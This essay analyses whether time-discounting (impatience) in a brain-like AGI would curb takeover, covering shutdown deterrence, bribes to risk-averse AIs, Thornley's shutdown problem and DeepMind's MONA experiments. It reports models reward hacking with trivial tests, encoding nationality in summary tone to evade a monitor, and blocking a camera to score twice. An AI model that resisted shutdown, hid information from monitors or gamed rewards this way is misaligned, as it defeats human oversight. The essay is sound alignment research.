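But an AGI that discounts exponentially never reaches a deadline, because it always cares about the next few hours. It would keep any power that kept bringing it reward. Impatience changes how much immediate reward it would accept in exchange for that power. Suppose that control of a data center brings it 10 units of reward a day. With a discounting half-life of a day, permanent control is worth only about 14 units to it, so people could get the data center back by offering 15 units immediately. With a half-life of ten years, they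 would have to offer about 53,000. Either trade requires people to have something that the AGI wants and can't take.

### Punishments that come too late

An impatient AGI is also harder to deter with threats, because it puts little value on its future. Carlsmith compares controlling an AI's incentives to hiring a contractor who wants money for himself. The client pays him, keeps him away from the company bank account, and relies partly on the law to deter him from stealing. If the contractor is impatient enough, the prospect of a trial next year won't deter him.

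Steep discounting also weakens the threat of shutdown. If an AGI earns one unit of reward a day and discounts future reward with a half-life of a day, its whole future is worth about 1.44 units to it. Even certain and immediate shutdown would deter it only from thefts worth less than that. If shutdown would come a week after the theft, the AGI would value the loss at only 0.011 units, or about 16 minutes' worth of reward. An AGI with a half-life of a year would value the loss at more than 500 units, with or without the week's delay.

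Animals also tend to underrate delayed punishments. *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting* gives the human example of someone who spends a whole paycheck at a bar and faces eviction weeks later. In the paper's experiments, rats discounted a delayed punishment less when cues predicted it. An immediate warning from a monitoring system might have the same effect on a brain-like AGI if the AGI's reward function made the warning itself unpleasant.

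Dread could even make a late punishment worse than an early one. Some researchers have found that people and animals prefer to get a painful shock over with, while others have found the opposite (Zech, Schäble and Kalenscher, 2022, *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats*).

The study of warning cues also found that how steeply rats discounted punishments was independent of how steeply they discounted rewards. Designers might therefore try to make an AGI impatient for rewards but patient about punishments, so that delayed punishments would still deter it. But such an AGI would have a new reason to seek long-range power, because taking control from humans would protect it from every punishment they could impose later.

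### Cooperation over many rounds

People often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. The standard model of this is the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two parties choose in every round whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 units of reward if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose each side follows a strategy that never forgives: it cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. With a discount factor of γ per round, an AGI that always cooperates gets

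3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

If it cheats now, it gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. A discount factor of 0.5 means a half-life of one round, so the AGI will cooperate only if its half-life is at least as long as the time between dealings. With a half-life of a day, it would deal honestly with a customer it saw every hour but cheat a supplier it saw once a week.

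The threshold also depends on how much cheating would bring. If cheating brought 3.5 units instead of 5, a discount factor of 0.2 would be enough to sustain cooperation. Developers could therefore make an impatient AGI more reliable by splitting a large contract into small hourly exchanges, which reduces the temptation to cheat and shortens the gap between rounds. But if each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.56.

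If cheating meant a takeover worth 1,000 units, even a patient AGI would need a discount half-life of about 346 rounds to resist. The prospect of future dealings was never likely to prevent a takeover on its own. Impatience mostly removes the protection that repeated dealings give against ordinary fraud and broken promises.

### Rulers who expect to leave soon

An AGI's patience would also affect how it treated people after it gained power. The economist Mancur Olson, in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), contrasts two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit plunders a place and moves on, so he has no reason to leave anything behind. A stationary bandit robs the same people year after year, so he does better by taxing only part of what they produce and protecting them from other thieves, because they will then produce more. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a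 Chinese warlord of the 1920s who suppressed bandits. Most of Feng's subjects seem to have much preferred him to a roving bandit known as White Wolf.

A ruler who stops caring about the future becomes a roving bandit again. In Olson's example, an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield in that year, refusing to pay his debts, and printing money. Suppose a ruler can tax a farm for 10 coins a year or seize it and sell it for 100. He will seize it if his discounting half-life is less than about seven years. An impatient AGI in control of a company might similarly sell the machinery and stop maintaining the buildings.

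Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether stationary bandits are much better than roving ones. Olson assumes that stationary bandits behave roughly like profit-maximizing businesses, and the post offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson's argument is even weaker for an AGI, because a stationary bandit protects his subjects only as long as he needs what they produce. Even a very patient AGI could have no use for people if it had its own robots and power plants.

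In *On the Ends of the State* (2021), Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues tested Olson's idea in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. They studied the FDLR, an armed group descended partly from forces that carried out the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Before 2009, it controlled 18 of the 239 villages in their data, where it ran courts and collected about $500 a year per village in poll taxes, six times what it took by pillaging. In 2009, about 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove it into a nearby forest. It could still raid its old villages at night, but it could no longer tax most of them.

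The share of these villages that the FDLR pillaged in a year rose from 5% to 34%, with no such rise elsewhere. Henn and colleagues found no significant increase in attacks meant to capture territory or punish villagers, or in attacks by other armed groups, so war and revenge are unlikely to explain the change. A former fighter told them that those who prefer to pillage do so because "they know they cannot stay".

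The operation shortened the FDLR's time horizon, but it also cut off the group's main income, and fighters who can't collect taxes may pillage simply to eat. The horizon shrank because the fighters could expect to profit from the villages for less time, not because they had become less patient. An AGI that expected humans to shut it down soon might plunder for the same reason, whatever its discount rate.

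*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a later version of the study, adds that plunder did not increase where the government negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them. But negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

### Paying an AGI to cooperate

Humans could negotiate with an AGI too, by paying it not to rebel. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs so that a small payment would be enough.

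Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, only an offer of more than half the universe will persuade it to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill would instead make it *risk-averse* in resources, which means that each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100. In their main example, the value it puts on money is

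value = 1 − e^(−0.01 × dollars)

This can never exceed 1, so an even chance of taking over the universe is worth at most 0.5. Now suppose that humans promise the AI x dollars for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51% chance they will pay. It will cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which is true once x reaches about $394. If it thought there was only a 49% chance of payment, no sum would be enough. The scheme therefore depends on the AI trusting the promise more than it trusts its own chances of winning. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it would fail with an AI that was nearly certain to win.

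A small payment is attractive to a risk-averse AGI if it is more certain than the takeover, and to an impatient one if it comes sooner. The next table shows the smallest payment that would stop an AGI from attempting a takeover worth $1 trillion, again with a 50% chance of success and a 51% chance that humans will pay. The patient AGIs don't discount, and the impatient ones discount with a half-life of one day.

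| Type of AGI | Takeover and payment both immediate | Payment immediate, takeover pays off in 30 days | Takeover immediate, payment in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, not risk-averse | $980 billion | $980 billion | $980 billion |
| Impatient, not risk-averse | $980 billion | $913 | about $10²¹ |
| Patient, risk-averse | $394 | $394 | $394 |
| Impatient, risk-averse | $394 | much less than a cent | no sum is enough |

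Impatience reduces the payment needed to secure an AGI's cooperation only if the payment arrives well before the AGI would benefit from a takeover. An early payment is also easier to make credible, because people can simply pay at once. A promise to pay in ten years is harder to believe, partly because, as Thornley and MacAskill note, society may have changed radically by then.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying an AI a lump sum soon for a single action, such as revealing that it is misaligned, and a wage for continuing work. If the AI discounts at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394. If its discounting has a half-life of a day, it would barely count wages beyond the first week, and the wage would have to be about $273 a day to have the same present value. That could still be affordable, since Thornley and MacAskill think a day of work by a superintelligence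 would be worth far more than $1,000.

Paying an AI is harder when people can't judge its work until later, as with research on how to align AIs. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for such work once people can evaluate the results. If the AI discounts at 10% a year, a five-year wait raises the necessary payment from $394 to only $633. If the value it places on a future payment halves with each day of delay, a one-week wait would raise the necessary payment to about $50,000, and a 30-day wait would raise it to more than $400 billion.

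### Could an AGI be both impatient and risk-averse?

Those last figures assume that the AGI discounts money first and then works out how much the smaller sum is worth to it. A brain-like AGI might instead discount the reward that the money brings when it arrives. If that reward can never exceed 1, a payment a week away is worth at most 1/128 to an AGI with a half-life of a day, however large the payment is. Designers who combined the two traits in this way would have to pay on time. Even with an unlimited budget, the longest the payment could lag behind the takeover's payoff would be

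half-life × log₂(chance of payment ÷ chance of successful takeover)

If the chances are 51% and 50% and the half-life is a day, this is only 41 minutes. If the chances are 90% and 10%, it is a little over three days.

Late payment also makes small thefts more tempting to an impatient AI. Thornley and MacAskill's example AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If it also valued rewards half as much for each day of delay, it would steal the $10 whenever the payment was more than about two and a half days away. Outsiders could exploit this impatience with bribes. Risk aversion protects an AI against an enormous bribe that it doesn't expect to receive, but an impatient AI might choose a modest bribe today over its wages next week.

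Impatience and risk aversion can each make up for a weakness in the other. A risk-averse AGI that was certain to win would still rebel, but it might not if it were also impatient and the takeover would take a month. An impatient AGI might attempt a takeover that needed only an hour, but if it were also risk-averse and likely to fail, an immediate payment could persuade it not to. Neither trait would do much to prevent a takeover that was both fast and almost certain to succeed.

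Training an AI to be risk-averse may also make it more impatient, whether or not its developers want that. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character that valued money by the formula above. They used open-ended decisions about matters such as personal finance and research budgets to train four language models to respond as if they had been given such a description. The models became more risk-averse, to varying degrees. All four also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards in a separate set of questions. This was the largest consistent side effect. The models' inclination to seek power changed only modestly.

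The result comes from language models' answers to questions, so it doesn't show how a brain-like AGI would discount, or that the models would give up much for an earlier reward. Still, it is a reason to test for risk aversion and impatience together. If a developer trained an AGI to be risk-averse and then relied on delayed payments to motivate its alignment research, the same training might have made those payments less attractive.

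Models that haven't had this training are much less risk-averse than the proposal requires. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), when the stakes were low, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's average payoff to avoid the risk. At stakes of $10 million, they gave up roughly 15%. Thornley and MacAskill's example AI would accept about $70 instead of a 50% chance of $10 million.

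## Could an impatient AGI do long-term work, and would developers keep it impatient?

A company that made its AGI too impatient to seek power over a long period would still want it to run drug trials, design aircraft and build up businesses. That work takes months or years and brings most of its reward at the end, so an AGI that impatient wouldn't do it without rewards along the way.

Under exponential discounting, a plan becomes worthwhile once the AGI's discount half-life reaches the plan's delay divided by log₂ of its gain, where the gain is the plan's reward as a multiple of what the AGI could earn right away. Ordinary projects usually bring modest gains, while a takeover could bring an enormous one. The next table uses a gain of 2 for a project and 1,000 for a takeover.

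| Plan | Shortest half-life at which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Month-long project | 30 days |
| Year-long project | 1 year |
| Month-long takeover | 3 days |
| Year-long takeover | 37 days |
| Ten-year takeover | 1 year |

As designers shorten the half-life, the AGI loses interest in a year-long project well before a year-long takeover. With these gains, no half-life would leave the AGI willing to do the project but not the takeover unless the takeover takes about ten times as long as the project.

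Designers could offer a bigger reward for finishing the project. If the reward were a thousand times what the AGI could earn right away, a discounting half-life of three days would be enough for a month-long project. But the bigger reward would also make a takeover more tempting, because an AGI that seized control of its own rewards could collect it repeatedly.

### Patience and the shutdown button

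Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control whether anyone presses its shutdown button. The theorem covers any agent that would, in at least one case, accept less reward now for more later. Thornley argues that an agent without even this much patience would be of little use. Each action begins a new time step, so the agent would never look past its next action and would seem to be "flailing wildly".

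The proof in the published version, *The shutdown problem*, links two preferences. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts:

- It prefers 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow to 5 on each day, because it is patient enough to give up one fact now for three later.
- It prefers 5 facts on each day to 5 today followed by shutdown.

It must then also prefer 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to keep anyone from pressing the button. By similar reasoning, an agent that prefers shutdown will give up facts to bring it about.

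In this example the agent gains three extra facts as well as another day, so the theorem doesn't show how much reward it would give up for survival alone. By the earlier calculations, an AGI with a half-life of a day would give up about 16 minutes' worth of reward to prevent a shutdown a week away, while one with a half-life of a year would give up more than 500 days' worth.

Developers might instead train an agent to dislike tampering with the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that some natural responses to Thornley drop the assumption that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident this dislike was strong and general enough. Impatience would make a strong enough dislike easier to train, because it would have to outweigh only 16 minutes of reward instead of 500 days.

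Thornley is also exploring agents that have no preference between some pairs of outcomes. Such an agent might prefer more facts to fewer when two futures end at the same time, but have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. It could then be patient about its work without resisting shutdown, but it would still have reasons to gather money and influence while running.

### Letting people supply the patience

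Another way around the trade-off is to keep the AGI short-sighted and have people judge the long-term promise of each of its actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this into a training method at Google DeepMind called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (*myopic* means short-sighted).

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest total of

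reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgment that someone makes today:

reward now + overseer's approval of the action

For a long task, training goes as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a plan or sending an email.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI, scores how much the step seems likely to help with the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't wait to see what happens.
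3. Training adjusts the agent's behavior in that step using only this score and any immediate reward.
4. When later steps bring rewards of their own, those rewards don't change how the agent learns to take the earlier step.

The discount factor between steps is effectively zero. The agent can still carry out a ten-year plan, because the overseer can approve today of a step whose benefits will come in ten years. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this rule, training gives the agent no incentive to influence its later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present opinion, including by misleading the overseer if that works.

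Developers can also limit the agent to looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Like the oracle's cut-off date, this gives later rewards no influence, however large they are.

### What the experiments found

The researchers wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps, where an early step sets up a later payoff. Seeking power to use later has the same structure, but none of their tests involved an agent gaining power over people.

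In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct test cases, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole task. Suppose thorough and trivial test cases both earn 0.9, and the code then earns 0.5 against the thorough ones and 0.9 against the trivial ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.4 and 1.8, so it favors trivial test cases. MONA compares only the rewards for the test cases, which are both 0.9, so it doesn't favor trivial ones.

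The results followed this pattern across ten training runs for each method. Models with ordinary training learned to write overly simple test cases and earned high rewards, but their code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA models earned less reward and wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much MONA would help in normal use.

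In another test, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

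The last test used a small grid, where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera with a box could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from the published neural-network runs. Heath replaced the perfect overseer, which had exact knowledge of the game, with one that had learned from examples to recognize good and bad behavior.

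| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The bottom row is much weaker evidence than the others. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly failed at the task. Agents that have barely learned to push a box may not have learned to cheat either. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. A longer run could show whether a learned overseer prevents a competent agent from cheating.

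Farquhar and colleagues found a clearer limit of MONA in the loan test. They based approval on what happened when a separate, unchanging copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The agent soon learned to slip nationality into its summaries again, because this led to better decisions and therefore more approval. For MONA to work, the overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without using the step's real results.

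### What approval can't teach

That restriction can also rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They intended the method for later systems that learn strategies people can't understand, and didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could usually catch and correct. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still argue that approval keeps the method competitive, since the agent has an incentive to carry out any long plan whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

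Byrnes is much more pessimistic about this for brain-like AGI. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, first published in 2023, he discusses an earlier version of the idea that he learned from Holden Karnofsky, in which the AGI also thinks in a sealed environment. He accepts that it would stop developers from accidentally rewarding small grabs for power until they grew into large ones. But he calls the loss of ability "potentially infinite", meaning the AGI might never do anything significant.

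In one of his examples, an AGI designing an airplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be exactly the right question, but to know that, the overseer would need to understand most of what the AGI has worked out about the design so far. Because the AGI cares only about the score, not the airplane, the overseer must be able to tell this question apart from thousands of similar ones that would achieve nothing, not just recognize it as reasonable.

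The AGI's own uncertainty causes a similar problem. Suppose it asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it isn't sure of a rule. The overseer can't easily tell whether the AGI already knows the rule, and training rewards it for whichever request looks best.

An AGI with a one-day half-life would have less trouble with short tasks than a pure MONA agent. It would care whether the supplier answered within the hour and whether the answer was useful, so it could learn from its own results. It would need an overseer's approval only for benefits that arrive after several days. But it would also have an incentive to carry out schemes that bring rewards within a day, and pure MONA is meant to remove that incentive.

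Approval also shifts some of the problem to the overseers. If a company's overseers approve of every step that brings in more money, customers and computers, they are rewarding the AGI for accumulating power on the company's behalf. The AGI's impatience doesn't limit how far ahead the overseers look.

### Can an AGI think about next year without caring about it?

To earn approval for long-term work, an AGI has to think well about the distant future. Participants in one forum debate disagreed about whether it could do this without coming to care about that future.

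One participant argued that short-sighted goals don't keep an agent's thinking short-sighted. Even an agent that cares only about the next minute will think of a rock as a lasting object, because that is the easiest way to predict what the rock will do in that time. The participant expected an agent that was good at making things happen to acquire long-term strategies in the same way, and long-term goals along with them. Nobody knows how to separate the two, and most programs capable of long-term thought would probably have long-term goals.

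Others replied that an agent can know a rock will last for centuries and not care. An agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so an AI could understand the future perfectly and still prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. The first participant agreed that such an AI was possible, but thought it very unnatural and therefore hard to build.

The brain-like design somewhat supports the idea that predicting long-term outcomes can be separated from caring about them. Its world model learns by predicting what will happen, while its value function learns from reward. A person can forecast an election in a distant country without caring who wins, and an AGI could presumably do the same.

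But Byrnes describes how training could lead an AGI to care about later results. The overseer's scores depend partly on what the overseer expects to happen next year. An AGI that wants to predict those scores will therefore make its own forecasts, and its value function may learn to rate plans with good forecasts highly. Training won't correct this, because wanting the project to succeed next year and wanting approval today lead to the same actions. Byrnes expects that if several value functions fit past rewards equally well, the AGI will tend to keep the first one it finds.

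The two desires would lead to different actions only in an unfamiliar situation, such as a chance to help the project by escaping the overseer's control. A low score could then come too late to change the AGI's mind. If Byrnes is right, an AGI could want things that take years even if its training gave it no incentive to look beyond the next step.

An explicit discount on forecast results might help, because it would reduce the value of next year's success regardless of how the AGI came to want it. Designers would have to exempt the overseer's approval, which arrives immediately, and keep it separate from the AGI's own forecast. That would be difficult if a single learned score covers the whole plan.

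### From language models to a brain-like design

MONA's main results come from language models with two steps per task and from an agent on a small grid. Byrnes warns in *The technical alignment problem* against drawing conclusions about brain-like AGI from language models, because he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people. The model in the loan test could already write a sensible summary before MONA training. A brain-like AGI would have to learn far more from the results of its own actions, so a rule against learning from results would probably limit its abilities more.

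The agent on the grid learned from reward alone, which makes it more like a brain. But it didn't think up plans or hold ideas in mind, and those abilities could weaken the barrier between steps. As with the sweater upstairs, a reward can attach directly to an idea held in mind. If an AGI kept the idea of a long plan in mind from one step to the next, approval for the second step could raise the value of that idea, which also guided the first. Designers would have to prevent this, perhaps by limiting what the AGI could remember between steps, which would make it worse at long projects.

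The experiments therefore support the narrow claim that an agent is less likely to learn schemes connecting an earlier step to later rewards when those rewards can't influence how it learns to take that step. They don't show that a brain-like AGI trained this way would lack long-term desires.

### Pressure to lengthen the half-life

Even if a short half-life worked, developers would have reasons to lengthen it, because customers would want long projects finished. One of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity is that there will be strong incentives to build AIs that plan. He discusses how useful such systems would be, whether the available techniques favor them, and whether planning might emerge as a by-product of greater sophistication. These are reasons to expect planning rather than patience, since an AGI with a half-life of an hour would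 still plan.

Byrnes's argument about competition is more direct. He argues that a less cautious company would overtake one whose AGI had no preferences about the future. But he doesn't conclude that a capable AGI must care only about future results. People also care about things like how they behave while pursuing their goals, and human societies still developed science and a global economy.

Impatience would be less of a handicap, but developers would face constant pressure to relax it. Each time they doubled the half-life, they would double the length of both the projects their AGI would take on and the takeovers it would consider. A company that had safely moved from one day to two would immediately benefit commercially from moving to four, while the added danger might not show up in any test.

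Developers are quickly extending the length of tasks that AI agents can do, although current agents run on language models and are not brain-like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures an AI's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving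 exponentially.

If time horizons kept doubling every four months, AI agents would reach tasks that take a person a full working year (2,000 hours) about 30 months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in estimating how long people need could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move the date by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

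The trend is weaker evidence of pressure for patience than it looks, because it measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI has to wait. An AGI that works 20 times as fast as a person would finish a 12-hour task in 36 minutes, and if its discounting had a half-life of a day, the reward at the end would keep 98% of its weight. At 100 times human speed, it would finish a year's work in 20 hours, and the reward would keep 56%. Developers could therefore sell a lot of long, difficult work without making their AGI more patient, as long as the work was mostly thinking.

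Progress has also been slower on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The article explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. For such work, developers may have to train on people's judgments of each step because the results come too late to learn from. That would give them a commercial reason to use something like MONA.

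Developers would be under the most pressure to make an AGI patient where results are easy to measure but slow to arrive, as in running a factory or a chain of shops. A company could pay people to judge every decision the AGI made, but it would probably be cheaper to lengthen the half-life and let the AGI learn from the profits.
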